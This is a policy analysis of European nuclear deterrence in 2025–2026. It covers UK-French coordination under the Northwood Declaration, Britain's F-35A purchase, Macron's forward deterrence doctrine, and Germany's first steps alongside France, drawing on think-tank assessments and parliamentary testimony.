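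In a crisis, France and Britain would need to coordinate their signals to Russia. If France sent extra submarines to sea as a warning and Britain did nothing, Moscow might conclude that the two disagreed. IISS therefore includes alert levels, submarine departures and other signals among the things they could plan together. Britain would also want to know in advance if a French president was considering the single "final warning" strike in French doctrine, since Russia might retaliate against both countries. The Lancaster House 2.0 declaration includes a secure communication system linking the two governments, which could matter a good deal in such a crisis.

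The most ambitious step IISS considers is for Britain and France to draw up complementary strike plans alongside their national ones, so that their forces could avoid wasting scarce warheads on the same targets. That would require sharing the kind of secrets that their teams at Valduc keep from each other.

### What has happened since

The Steering Group met for the first time on 10 December 2025, in Paris. According to the UK Government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration* (2025), its members, including senior British officials, also watched Poker, the French air force's rehearsal of a nuclear raid, which no foreign officials had attended before. Italy had lent a tanker aircraft to a French nuclear exercise in 2022, but reportedly for operational reasons, according to IISS.

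CSIS suggested that British aircraft should take part next, perhaps as escorts, and that the exercise should extend beyond French territory. Both happened about eight months later, on 20 and 21 October 2026, when British Typhoon fighters escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike called Rummy. The aircraft flew from the Saint-Dizier air base over the Mediterranean. No nuclear weapons were involved, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026). Escorts matter in a real raid because the Rafales would have to fly fairly close to their targets, and with Typhoons in that role, France could use fewer of its own fighters as escorts.

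By then Andy Burnham was prime minister. IISS had warned in 2025 that political change, particularly the rise of nationalist governments, could weaken the agreement. Burnham's arrival was a much milder test, and cooperation continued. Euronews' *Macron and Burnham hail stronger UK-France ties in first talks* (2026) reported that the two leaders first held talks in London on 3 September. The Typhoons flew seven weeks later.

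The Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026), a statement dated 10 November, followed a meeting of the group in London. The two sides agreed to begin using each other's national trials facilities, which goes beyond the shared laboratory of 2010, though they gave no details. They also praised forward deterrence, the policy Macron had announced in March. Healey had said that an adversary threatening British or French vital interests "could" face the combined strength of both forces. The group said it "would", which is slightly stronger but may only be loose drafting. The group did not extend the warning to threats against the rest of Europe.

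All the specific steps the governments have announced involve aircraft, research or meetings. They have not announced any coordination of patrols by their submarines, which are their most important nuclear forces. They probably would not announce it if it had begun, so outsiders cannot tell how far it has gone.

### The pull of NATO and the United States

Britain does its nuclear planning within NATO and France does not, which makes detailed cooperation between them difficult. British planners work with NATO on plans that they cannot necessarily show to the French, and NATO cannot build French weapons into its own plans. Britain has been careful to show that it remains committed to NATO. When it welcomed Macron's proposals in March 2026, it repeated in the Cabinet Office's *Statement by the United Kingdom on UK-France nuclear policy and cooperation* (2026) that its deterrent remained declared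 to the defence of NATO.

CSIS sees Britain's membership of both arrangements as an advantage because Britain could act as a bridge between them. Kippen, a former British civil servant, thinks most NATO members have no realistic prospect of their own nuclear agreement with France. In Kippen's view, they will have to trust that Britain has brought its planning somewhat into line with France's, and that this would make France a member of the Nuclear Planning Group in practice during a war. This expects a lot from the Northwood Declaration, in which the leaders say their forces contribute to the security of "the Alliance" but do not undertake to coordinate with NATO's plans.

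Britain also depends on the United States for its missiles. Allison (2026) explains in *Britain deepens nuclear ties with France and Australia* that Trident and its supporting systems come from American factories, and that Britain bought rights to a number of missiles in a shared pool under a 1963 agreement, amended for Trident in 1982. The warheads are British, and the Royal Navy operates the system independently, so an American president has no veto over a launch. But if the United States stopped supplying and supporting the missiles, Britain would probably struggle to keep them in service over the following years. This dependence also limits what Britain can do with France. CSIS says that American and British components are hard to separate, and that any joint work involving them would need careful coordination with Washington. Britain may therefore need American consent for parts of an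 arrangement meant to insure Europe against American withdrawal. IISS doubts that Moscow takes Northwood seriously, because Moscow tends to see the British force as an extension of the American one.

### The F-35A purchase

On 24 June 2025, sixteen days before the Northwood Declaration, the British government made a more expensive nuclear decision when it announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters and join NATO's nuclear sharing. According to Joint Forces News' *UK to Purchase F-35A and Join NATO Nuclear Mission* (2025), the F-35As would replace 12 of the F-35Bs it had planned to buy. Unlike the F-35B, the F-35A cannot fly from Britain's aircraft carriers, so Britain would have 12 fewer carrier-capable jets than planned. The Arms Control Association reports that the government called the purchase the biggest strengthening of Britain's nuclear posture in a generation.

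The F-35As that Britain plans to buy would carry American bombs. The Aviationist's *United Kingdom to Buy F-35A Lightning for Tactical Nuclear Strike Role* (2025) notes that a British nuclear mission would need approval from both the US president and the prime minister. Chatham House's *The UK purchase of F35As increases reliance on US systems* (2025) argues that the aircraft will give NATO's nuclear mission some spare capacity but will not improve British deterrence, and will take money from other systems that Britain urgently needs. This criticism is right if the aircraft are meant as insurance against an American refusal to act.

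The F-35As make more sense as an attempt to keep the United States involved. Britain would take a larger role in nuclear sharing at a time when Washington wanted Europeans to do more, and Healey tied the decision to a "NATO-first approach", as Aviation Week's *UK Confirms F-35A Order Plans To Boost Nuclear Mission* reports. Nothing Britain has announced under the Northwood Declaration looks as expensive as these dozen new fighters. Together, the purchase and the declaration suggest that Britain's first priority was to preserve the American guarantee, and that it wanted closer ties with France in case that guarantee failed.

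The purchase has moved slowly. In June 2026, European Pravda's *ЗМІ* (2026) relayed press claims that Britain might abandon it. A month later, Aviation Week's *UK Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission* reported that officials were still working out how many aircraft the mission needed and how to refuel them. Thomas (2026), in *UK claims "expanding" F-35 fleet but no new fighters until 2030s*, reported that no new F-35s would arrive this decade. The Ministry of Defence confirmed in October that it still intended to buy the 12. Britain has therefore begun nuclear cooperation with France in the air, using Typhoons it already owned, years before its new role in NATO begins.

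Some experts want Britain to have an air-launched weapon of its own. *The UK’s return to ‘the sub-strategic nuclear game’*, a 2026 paper by Bowen for the think tank Policy Exchange, argues for a second nuclear system under British control. CSIS thinks the F-35A purchase leaves room for a separate Franco-British airborne system. The two countries' weapons laboratories would have to work together much more closely, and they might need a warhead design free of American components. The system would give a prime minister an alternative to firing from a submarine, and using it would not require Washington's permission.

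## The forward deterrence policy of March 2026

French presidents customarily give a major speech on nuclear weapons in each term. Macron gave his second on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the base near Brest from which France's missile submarines sail. The French Ministry of Defence treats the latest such speech as the only authoritative statement of nuclear doctrine, so the exact wording of *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026) matters. Macron announced that France would build more warheads and stop publishing how many it had. He also set out *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence, the framework he had promised on television almost ten months earlier. Under it, allies can join French nuclear exercises and may temporarily host French strategic aircraft.

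### Why France wants more warheads

Macron gave four reasons for enlarging the arsenal: rivals' improving defences, the rise of regional powers, the possibility of adversaries acting together, and the spread of nuclear weapons. He mentioned North Korea's support for Russia's war in Ukraine and Russia's extreme dependence on China as examples of adversaries drawing closer. The increase is France's first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*.

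A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how his reasons could lead to a bigger arsenal, though he did not describe a war in which the present one would be too small. Suppose a president wants 40 warheads to reach their targets in Russia. France needs to fire 40 if Russian defences stop none, 50 if they stop one in five, and about 67 if they stop two in five. If the president also wants to be able to do the same to China, in case it joins in, the last figure doubles to about 133. The one French submarine normally at sea carries an estimated 80 warheads, which is enough for the first three cases but not the fourth.

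The argument that better defences require France to have more nuclear weapons is hard to reconcile with French claims about those weapons. Macron said in the same speech that France's newest submarine warhead was optimised to get through any defence, and the French Ministry of Defence declares in its 2026 brochure that the sword will always beat the shield.

Emmanuelle Maitre, of the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique in Paris, made a better argument to the National Assembly's defence committee on 1 April. She said that confidence in getting through today's defences was high, but that France would be unwise to rule out technological breakthroughs that might change this (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2026). On that view, the extra warheads are a precaution in case defences improve.

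Maitre also suggested that France wants a larger arsenal to show adversaries and partners that it recognizes how much the world has deteriorated, even if more weapons do not automatically bring a major strategic gain. Fayet suspects that France wants to reassure allies, though French officials have always denied that the size of the arsenal has anything to do with protecting Europe. Their denial is at least consistent, because if France threatens the same ruinous strike whether Russia attacks Lyon or Warsaw, protecting Warsaw requires a president willing to order that strike but no extra warheads.

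Macron gave neither a number nor a date for the increase. Fayet reports that Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, has mentioned producing the new warheads by 2030. Olivier Zajec, a professor at Jean Moulin University in Lyon who testified alongside Maitre, said there was no question of France going beyond 500 or 1,000 warheads. The supply of material also limits the increase. France has dismantled its plants for making weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, so new warheads have to reuse material from old ones. The ministry says that an arsenal of just under 300 is half the Cold War maximum. At a rough guess, the old warheads might therefore supply enough material for a few hundred new ones. France must also keep producing tritium, a gas its warheads need, because half of any stock decays every 12 years.

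The new warheads could go on submarines or aircraft. Fayet says that France might put more of them on each M51 submarine missile or build more ASMPA-R cruise missiles, which carry one each. Macron announced no additional submarines or Rafales. Putting more warheads at sea would help France get through missile defences and leave it with more after a surprise attack, but France would also lose more warheads if it lost the submarine on patrol. More cruise missiles would probably do more for forward deterrence, because France has only about one nuclear cruise missile per aircraft. Any it sent abroad now would leave fewer at home, and Macron's 2025 conditions rule out weakening France's own defence.

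On 6 October 2026, the submarine Le Vigilant fired an unarmed M51.3, the newest version of the M51 missile, off Brittany. It was the first launch of that version from a submarine, according to Naharnet's *France test-fires new nuclear-capable missile* (2026), and came nearly a year after the version entered service. Macron watched from a warship and called the launch a "strong and clear message" to France's adversaries, as Blick's *Macron assiste à un tir de missile nucléaire* (2026) reports. One flight cannot show how reliable a missile is, but Britain has not had a successful test launch in over a decade.

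### Missing words and secret numbers

Fayet noticed that several familiar expressions from earlier speeches were missing. Previous presidents threatened "unacceptable damage". Macron said instead that no state, however powerful, could escape a French strike, and that none, however vast, would recover from one. He did not say that France would target an enemy's "centres of power", a phrase in almost every presidential speech on nuclear deterrence since 2001. He also dropped "strict sufficiency", a term Nicolas Sarkozy introduced in 2008 for keeping no more weapons than deterrence requires.

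Taken literally, the new wording threatens greater damage than the old. Russia's leaders might find the loss of Moscow unacceptable, but Russia could eventually recover from it. Making recovery impossible would take more warheads and probably a wider range of targets, and Fayet thinks Macron's silence about targets may indicate such a shift. Maitre told the deputies that the change of wording did not alter the doctrine. Vautrin evidently agrees, since she still speaks of "unacceptable damage" in the Ministère des Armées interview *Time for Strategic Clarity*. The phrase also appears in the ministry's June brochure, so either the change was rhetorical or the ministry overlooked it.

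At the hearing, the Socialist deputy Anna Pic asked whether France had abandoned strict sufficiency. Maitre replied that Macron had chosen to drop the term but apparently not the principle, since a president still decides what France must be able to destroy and sizes the arsenal accordingly. That may well be true, but outsiders can no longer check it against a published total.

Macron said he was ending publication to cut short speculation, though secrecy tends to encourage it. Fayet sees some advantages: an enemy cannot tell how large the increase is, and France has more room to bargain if arms control talks ever resume. But she thinks France has given up a moral advantage over more secretive nuclear states and given its critics an easy argument. The French Ministry of Defence replies that France will stay open about its doctrine, organisation, capabilities and modernisation programmes.

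Macron gave a clue to the number of warheads when he said that one French submarine carried almost a thousand times the power of the first nuclear bombs. Each French submarine warhead has about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, so a submarine would need 100 of them to reach a thousand times that power. The estimate of 80 warheads per submarine gives 800 times. Macron may have been rounding, so his remark proves little. Analysts will keep making such calculations, but they will have less information with which to correct their errors.

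### How forward deterrence is meant to work

France began with talks, and Macron named eight countries that had agreed to take part: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. Norway had joined by June. France is to set up a political body with each partner, modelled on its Nuclear Steering Group with Britain. France and each partner would share intelligence on threats, set up dedicated communications and try to reach a common understanding of how a war might escalate, especially before anyone used nuclear weapons. Fayet warns that so many separate dialogues could put a heavy load on French staff.

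The military part has four elements, and Macron said France would introduce them gradually:

1. Allies take part in French nuclear exercises. Fayet gives the example of the air force's Poker raids, which could extend beyond France.
2. France and its partners send signals to an adversary, including from outside French territory. Flying Rafales to an allied base during a crisis would be an obvious one.
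3. Allied conventional forces support French nuclear operations. Maitre told the deputies that partner aircraft would make a raid more robust and let France concentrate more of its own forces on protecting its nuclear weapons. British Typhoons rehearsed this in October 2026. Fayet adds that allies could also help French submarines disappear into the ocean as they leave port.
4. France temporarily deploys "elements of strategic forces" to allied countries when circumstances call for it.

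In the fourth case, Macron said the nuclear air force could spread across the continent "like an archipelago of forces", much as submarines disperse in the ocean, and complicate an enemy's calculations. The Rafales of the strategic air forces operate mainly from three bases, at Saint-Dizier, Istres and Avord. Russia would need 12 missiles to fire four at each base. If France also sent small groups to six allied bases, Russia would need 36 and would have to attack several more countries at once.

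Bases further east would also bring the aircraft closer to their targets. Saint-Dizier is well over 2,000 kilometres from Moscow, and Warsaw is about 1,150. With a missile range of perhaps 600 kilometres, a Rafale from Warsaw could fire roughly halfway to Moscow and would depend less on tankers. But Russia could reach those bases with many more of its own missiles, and crews there would have less warning.

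Macron said dispersing the aircraft would be very valuable "for us" before he turned to its value for partners, and the French Ministry of Defence likewise lists France's need for strategic depth first. The offer is more believable because France has a selfish reason to send aircraft to Sweden or Poland, whatever it would do if Russia attacked those countries.

Journalists and officials disagreed about what the aircraft might carry. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that France would allow temporary deployment of its "nuclear-armed aircraft" to allies. Fayet, who interviewed French officials that month, says several outlets misread the speech as an announcement that French weapons would go abroad. The policy does not exclude sending a Rafale with a nuclear weapon, for example to stand alert on an allied base in a crisis. But France would not store weapons there permanently and should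 not need special buildings. This arrangement is less extensive than the one for American bombs in Europe, which Macron had used as a comparison in May 2025.

Fayet also says France could keep its rule against flying its aircraft with nuclear weapons in peacetime. A weapon could therefore reach Poland only without French aircraft, or after the French president decided that peacetime had ended. Either would probably happen late in a crisis, when moving the weapons would be most dangerous and Russia would be watching for it.

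This weakens the comparison with nuclear sharing, because French crews at a Polish base would make a French response more likely only if they were there when the war started. With temporary deployments, a president has to decide during a crisis whether to send them. Sending them would show resolve, and deciding not to could signal to Moscow that France lacked it.

### What France will not share

Macron set limits on the role of allies before listing what they could do. France will not share the decision to use nuclear weapons, or the planning or execution of their use. It alone will define its vital interests. It will also give no guarantee "in the strict sense of the term", because a rigid guarantee would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce an adversary's uncertainty.

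Macron is right to see a danger in strict guarantees. If France gave one to Estonia, a small border incursion could force the French president to choose between nuclear war and a broken promise. Macron added that other nuclear alliances do not give strict guarantees either. That is true of NATO, but the United States partly makes up for it by giving allied pilots a role and planning jointly with allies, and France offers no equivalent.

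French presidents would also have few nuclear options in a crisis over an ally. Macron kept the single warning strike, which France would never repeat, and again ruled out battlefield weapons and a graduated nuclear response. If the warning failed, the only nuclear option left would be the full strike. Fayet notes that American analysts again criticized this as too inflexible, since US doctrine relies on smaller weapons to control escalation. The ministry holds that any nuclear use would irreversibly change the nature of a war, so it refuses to treat any nuclear weapon as a battlefield weapon.

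Caroline Colombier, a National Rally deputy, asked at the Assemblée nationale hearing whether working closely with allies might make an adversary doubt that France could act alone. Maitre answered that no leader believes the United States needs German or Belgian consent for a nuclear strike just because it holds exercises with those countries. She added that French forces must be able to carry out their whole mission without partners, and that partners' help would only improve how they do it.

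Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, raised a more serious doubt. Fayet reports that he called a larger European contribution to NATO's nuclear deterrence "appropriate and reasonable", but questioned whether France could offer a nuclear umbrella, because its deterrent was built to defend France. She thinks he misunderstands the French model, in which France defends its own vital interests abroad, not its allies' interests as such. A Polish minister might see little difference between her account and Colby's.

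The French Ministry of Defence's June brochure clarifies whether France would also protect countries that did not join the talks, which Macron had left open in 2025. It states that France's vital interests in Europe are not limited to the participating countries, and that there can be no "two-speed" Europe. This reassures Estonia, which was not on the list, but it makes participation less valuable. Macron had promised partners that their territory would gain an "affirmed link" with the French deterrent, which is hardly special if other countries are equally covered.

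Zajec said some partners had taken the speech as a first step towards extending French vital interests to all of Europe, which it was not. This misreading would strengthen deterrence if Moscow shared it, but it might lead an ally to neglect its own defences. Fried stays closer to the text, describing adjustments to scale, signalling and scope that leave the Gaullist foundations in place.

### Conventional support

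Without strong conventional forces, a French president facing a small attack on an ally might have to choose between doing very little and threatening nuclear war. Macron therefore devoted much of the speech to *épaulement*, the conventional support that would let Europe fight and contain a conflict below the nuclear threshold. He mentioned recent missile attacks on nuclear-armed states and said that Europe might one day be in a similar position. Maitre's examples were Ukrainian strikes on Russia and Iranian strikes on Israel, which nuclear weapons had not prevented.

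Macron wanted allies to help fill three gaps. The table combines his description with Fayet's assessment of April 2026 and Vautrin's interview.

| Project | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| JEWEL | Detect and track incoming missiles with satellites and ground radars | France and Germany signed a letter of intent in October 2025. France is developing the first radar, Nostradamus. A shared command centre is planned. |
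| SAMP/T NG | Shoot down aircraft and conventional ballistic missiles | The most advanced of the three. Denmark and Ukraine have announced purchases. |
| ELSA | Develop long-range conventional missiles | Participants have signed letters of intent since 2024 and divided the work into areas. Britain, France and Germany plan to work on very long-range missiles. |

In April, Fayet thought that JEWEL had barely begun and that Europe was unlikely to have its own early warning system soon. She was harsher about long-range strike. France was not developing a ground-launched long-range conventional missile, because the government had not chosen between MBDA's cruise missile and ArianeGroup's ballistic missile. ELSA's members had also given little thought to how they would use such weapons.

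In her interview with the Ministère des Armées, Vautrin said an update to the military spending law would add €1.6 billion for air defence between 2026 and 2030, for a total of €6.9 billion since 2024. Another €1.2 billion would go to long-range strike, including conventional ballistic missiles. These sums might buy useful numbers of weapons by 2030, but early warning satellites and new missiles take years to develop, so for a while France will have to practise forward deterrence without much of the support that Macron considers necessary.

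Support from allies also helps reconcile the policy with Macron's rule that France will not pay for others' security. He called their help a fair division of effort from which France would clearly gain. At the Assemblée nationale hearing, Natalia Pouzyreff of Macron's party asked what compensation France might receive. Maitre preferred to speak of contributions, since partners would strengthen one another rather than buy protection. Zajec warned against letting the French nuclear force depend even marginally on outside money. A partner that pays for its own air defences helps France without gaining any influence over the French arsenal, which is probably why French officials like this form of burden-sharing.

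Aurélien Saintoul of La France insoumise, who had opposed Macron's offer in 2025, worried that conventional support would raise the nuclear threshold and imply that Europe could again be a battlefield. Maitre acknowledged that French military leaders had long kept quiet about preparing for a major conventional war for this reason, but she thought recent wars had made that silence untenable. Zajec was more concerned about which targets conventional missiles would hit. Striking a Russian supply depot would carry little risk of nuclear escalation, but Moscow might interpret the destruction of an early-warning radar that forms part of its nuclear defences as the start of a nuclear attack.

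France and Germany also disagree about missile defence. France insists that missile defence can never replace nuclear deterrence and that protecting a whole country is an illusion, but it accepts defending selected sites. Maitre saw common ground emerging and expected that both sides would have to compromise.

### The budget and Parliament

France spends an estimated €6–7 billion a year on nuclear deterrence, or 13 per cent of its defence budget, according to Fayet. She expects the modernisation programmes to proceed without raising that share. They include a third generation of submarines and, in the 2030s, a hypersonic cruise missile for the Rafale. Macron promised the first submarine, L'Invincible, for 2036, though Fayet says 2037. Vautrin said increases already planned for the defence budget would pay for the extra warheads. Outsiders cannot work out the cost per warhead because the number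 of extra warheads is secret.

The National Assembly votes on this money but did not vote on the new policy. An article on the website of ICAN France (2026), the French branch of an international campaign against nuclear weapons, complained of "a strategic shift without parliamentary debate". Left-wing parties called for a debate, including Saintoul's party, whose leader, Jean-Luc Mélenchon, promised to study the plan carefully. The government can reply that French presidents have always set nuclear doctrine and that Parliament approves the programmes that carry it out. Still, deputies are voting for a larger arsenal without a published figure for its size.

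The hearing of 1 April was a modest substitute, lasting less than two hours, and the committee questioned two researchers, Maitre and Zajec, rather than a minister. But the deputies asked good questions. Frank Giletti of the National Rally asked whether AI would strengthen deterrence or make it less stable. Maitre replied that few states seriously considered giving up human control of the decision to fire, and that AI's more immediate effects were on the less visible, technical side of nuclear operations. Zajec feared sudden escalation if a cyberattack or misread signal linked areas of conflict that governments had thought separate. Neither researcher discussed whether AI could help an enemy find French submarines.

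The speech met milder opposition than the campaign before it had suggested. In late February, the National Rally was reportedly considering proceedings to remove Macron from office over the deterrent. After the speech, Fayet writes, the conservative leader Bruno Retailleau was "reassured on the essentials", and Marine Le Pen welcomed Macron's refusal to share the weapons as if he had once planned to. Among politicians who had read the speech, the 2025 arguments about sharing the bomb had mostly ended.

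### Arms racing and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Marc Finaud, vice president of IDN, a French disarmament group, called the speech a "dangerous headlong rush" towards a greater risk of nuclear use. Macron and Vautrin deny that France is joining an arms race, and repeat that it does not try to match anyone else's arsenal. That is a fair answer if an arms race means a contest over numbers, because a moderate increase would leave the gap with Russia almost unchanged.

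But an arms race can also develop between warheads and missile defences. France is adding warheads partly because Russia and China are improving their defences, and they could respond by building more interceptors. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 to stop this sort of cycle, as Zajec reminded the deputies, but the treaty is no longer in force. The French increase is probably too small to drive such a race by itself, but France's stated reasons for it would justify further increases whenever a rival's defences improved.

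Russia's foreign ministry protested against the decision on 4 March. Zajec described the overall Russian reaction as very critical and often ironically disdainful, with more scorn for Macron than for what he had said. The French Ministry of Defence maintains that France threatens nobody and aims its deterrent at no particular state. Russia has fifteen times as many warheads as France, which weakens any Russian complaint about the size of the French arsenal.

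The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids nuclear-armed states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone else. France says forward deterrence complies because partners acquire no weapons and have no part in the decision to use them. This position is easier to defend than the American one because forward deterrence involves no permanent storage of weapons abroad.

The second question is harder for France. Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Maitre told the Assemblée nationale that the increase did not strictly violate the text but did not fully match its spirit. France argues that it never promised steady reductions, and that the path to zero can include periods of growth when the world becomes more dangerous. Vautrin and the ministry also note that France halved its arsenal after the Cold War, and the ministry adds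 that France ended nuclear tests and dismantled the plants that made its weapons material. Zajec expected strong criticism in Brazil, whose government could reply that the nuclear states alone decide when the world is too dangerous for them to disarm.

Both researchers expected the dispute to come up at the treaty's review conference, due to open in late April 2026. Maitre predicted very visible tension with non-nuclear states, but thought the French increase would look fairly minor beside China's expansion, the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites and Russia's occupation of nuclear power stations in Ukraine. Zajec thought the increase would give new material to critics who already accused the nuclear states of hypocrisy. He did not want France to dismiss these critics, because the treaty depends on the other members believing that the bargain is fair.

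Macron argued that forward deterrence would help to prevent proliferation, since Europeans who feel safer have less reason to build their own bombs. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) also treats preventing proliferation as one of the policy's main aims. The argument is plausible, but it depends on partners believing that France would protect them, which Macron had just refused to guarantee. Zajec thought American opposition was a stronger barrier. Colby had reaffirmed the American guarantee at a NATO meeting in February and, as Zajec understood him, had ruled out new nuclear states within the alliance. Zajec thought Germany, Poland and the Nordic countries were unlikely to get beyond talking about national bombs as long as Washington held to both positions.

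## Germany: from asking for talks to joining exercises

On 2 March 2026, the day of the Île Longue speech, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, published a nuclear agreement. In July two French Rafales landed at a German air base, and Merz promised that German forces would join a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. By early December there was no public sign that they had. Merz has insisted throughout that none of this replaces the American bombs in Germany.

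### From a campaign remark to a steering group

In February 2025, two days before winning the German election, Merz said that Germany should ask Britain and France about nuclear protection. He pursued the idea quietly in office, and at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 he disclosed that he was in exploratory talks with France. The talks had gone on for months by the time the two leaders published their agreement, according to Defense News (2026).

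He got less from Britain. A treaty that Britain and Germany signed in July 2025 mentions dialogue on nuclear issues, but the two countries have not announced a steering group or anything similar. They need one less because both sit in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, while France does not.

The *Joint declaration of President Macron and Chancellor Merz* (2026) set up a "high-ranking nuclear steering group" to discuss doctrine and the right mix of conventional forces, missile defence and French nuclear weapons. As first steps, the two leaders promised that within the year German conventional forces would take part in French nuclear exercises and Germans would visit French strategic sites, as Reuters' *France and Germany move closer on joint nuclear deterrence* (2026) reported.

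The president and the chancellor chair the group, which on paper puts it above the Franco-British one, which the French presidency and the Cabinet Office lead. Its agenda is narrower because Germany has no nuclear forces to coordinate. The Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026), where the two leaders meet with their foreign and defence ministers, said in its July conclusions that the confidential talks would focus on how conventional forces, long-range strike and missile defence fit together with nuclear deterrence. The stated aim is to "manage escalation beneath the nuclear threshold".

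### Why Germany is keeping the American bombs

The same council promised that the cooperation would "add to, not substitute for" NATO's nuclear deterrence and nuclear sharing. Merz repeated this to reporters that day (Höller, 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*). Germany's first defence strategy, published in April, also calls for the country to become an even stronger military ally of the United States (Flatoff, 2026, *German Military to Join French Nuclear Exercise for First Time*).

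Germany's actions match its statements. In October 2026 the air force sent three Tornados (LKZ, *Deutschland schickt Tornados zu Atomwaffenübung der Nato*, 2026) to Italy for Steadfast Noon, NATO's yearly nuclear exercise. Germany has also ordered 35 American F-35A fighters to take over the nuclear role from the Tornado, an expensive purchase that suggests the government does not expect to lose the American bombs soon.

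Germany has good reason to want both the American and French arrangements. German crews would fly some of the American bombs, so Berlin has a role in the mission and can refuse to take part. France offers no such role, and Großwald's *Germany Will Join a French Nuclear Exercise for the First Time* (2026) describes the arrangement as deliberately less than nuclear sharing. If Germany replaced the American arrangement with the French one, it would exchange a role in using the larger American arsenal for cooperation with France's smaller nuclear force.

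Merz is probably also considering how Washington would react. Flatoff notes that the United States has begun a six-month review of its forces in Europe while pressing Europeans to take primary responsibility for their own defence. If Merz had presented the Rafales as a substitute for the American bombs, he would have given any American official who wanted to withdraw them a reason to do so.

The weakness of this position is that a supplement matters most when American protection has failed, which is the case Merz least wants to discuss. He has not said publicly what Germany would need from France if the United States withdrew its nuclear bombs.

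### Two Rafales at Nörvenich

The first visible step came on 16 July 2026, when two Rafale Bs, the two-seat version that French nuclear crews fly, flew from Saint-Dizier to Nörvenich, an air base near Cologne. Großwald reports that on the way they refuelled from a French tanker alongside two Eurofighters of the German wing based at Nörvenich. The Defence and Security Council met at the base the next day and called the visit "the first operational step" in the two countries' strategic cooperation.

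It was a cautious step. Flatoff writes that the French armed forces ministry described the flight as conventional and said no nuclear forces took part. This seems to conflict with the council's statement that the aircraft came from the French Strategic Air Forces, but the ministry presumably meant that the Rafales carried no nuclear weapons and rehearsed no nuclear mission.

Using Nörvenich would give France one more place to disperse its Rafales but would do little to extend their reach. The base is roughly 2,100 kilometres from Moscow, and Saint-Dizier is about 2,340, so flying from Germany would shorten the trip by only about a tenth.

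Even that assumes France could fight from the base, which would take secure communications, guards, spare parts, trained ground crews, and a way to bring in and protect a nuclear weapon during a crisis. The July visit showed only that a Rafale can land at Nörvenich.

The timing was also partly due to the collapse in June of France and Germany's plan to build a joint fighter. The project was worth about $100 billion and was meant to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter by 2040, Ciobanu (2026) reported for the Associated Press. At the July meeting the two governments also reduced their joint tank project to a research programme, which in Großwald's view left the nuclear step as the substantive one. Macron and Merz needed a success, and putting two aircraft on a runway cost almost nothing. According to Ciobanu, they also wanted to lock in what they could before Macron leaves office, since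 his successor may not share his commitment to European cooperation.

### The exercise that Germany has promised

On 17 July, Merz said that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise by the end of 2026. He also wanted Germany to take part in later ones, according to the wire report *Weitere deutsche Teilnahmen an französischen Nuklearübungen geplant* (2026). Neither government named the exercise. Politico identified it as Poker and expected it in September, according to Flatoff and Höller.

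France did hold a Poker exercise in late September. *Άσκηση POKER* (Σταύρου, 2026), which draws on the French newspaper *Le Parisien*, describes dozens of aircraft flying from several bases and practising low-level flight against enemy fighters and jamming. Tankers, early-warning aircraft and Mirage 2000 fighters supported the Rafales. France flies all of these types itself, and the account mentions no German forces.

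A month later, the German defence journalist Wiegold (2026) wrote in *Merkposten* that, as far as was publicly known, Germany had not yet held an exercise like Rummy, which the British had just joined. Sweden then held its first exercise under forward deterrence, as Ruitenberg (2026) reported on 19 November in *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*. No comparable report about Germany had appeared by early December.

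The exercise has probably not happened yet. A few German officers might have watched Poker in September without an announcement, but the British government publicised Rummy within days, and Merz has good reason to publicise a promise kept. France runs Poker four times a year, so a winter exercise could still meet his 31 December deadline.

German forces still went to Italy that autumn to rehearse for nuclear war under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, which use American bombs. NATO kept the exercise scenario secret, according to ntv's *Deutsche Tornados trainieren nuklearen Ernstfall* (2026).

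If the French exercise takes place, Eurofighters could escort the Rafales as the British Typhoons did, and Germany could provide tankers or air defence. In *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (Ruitenberg, 2026), an analyst said the British flight was "a revolution" for a French force that had worked entirely alone since the 1960s. The French air force has had little practice including outsiders in this work, which may partly explain why it has started with one partner at a time.

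### What the treaties forbid and what they leave open

Two treaties limit Germany's role in nuclear deterrence. West Germany joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 as a non-nuclear state. Under Article II, it may not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or accept control over them from anyone, "directly or indirectly". The two German states and the four wartime allies agreed on the terms of reunification in the Two Plus Four Treaty of 1990. In Article 3, Germany renounces the manufacture, possession and control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

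The Two Plus Four Treaty is harder for Germany to leave than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Two Plus Four Treaty has no such clause. Its other parties are France, Britain, the United States and Russia, so if Germany built a bomb, it would break a promise to France and Britain, the two countries it is asking for protection.

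The 1990 treaty also limits where French aircraft could go. Article 5 bars foreign forces and nuclear weapons from being stationed or deployed in the former East Germany. Nörvenich is in the west, so the July visit raised no problem. The German air force's base at Laage, near the Baltic coast, would be much better placed to threaten Russia, but it is in the former East. An agreed minute to the treaty lets the German government decide what "deployed" means, so it might be able to argue that a short visit to Laage is allowed, but it could not argue the same for a French nuclear alert there.

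Both treaties restrict possession and control of nuclear weapons, which leaves much else open. The middle column below is an interpretation of their text, not a court ruling.

| Activity | Do the treaties allow it? | What Germany had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting French aircraft | Yes, in western Germany | Hosted two Rafales in July |
| Escorting or refuelling a French nuclear raid | Yes, since Germany never controls the weapon | Promised to join an exercise, with no public sign that it has |
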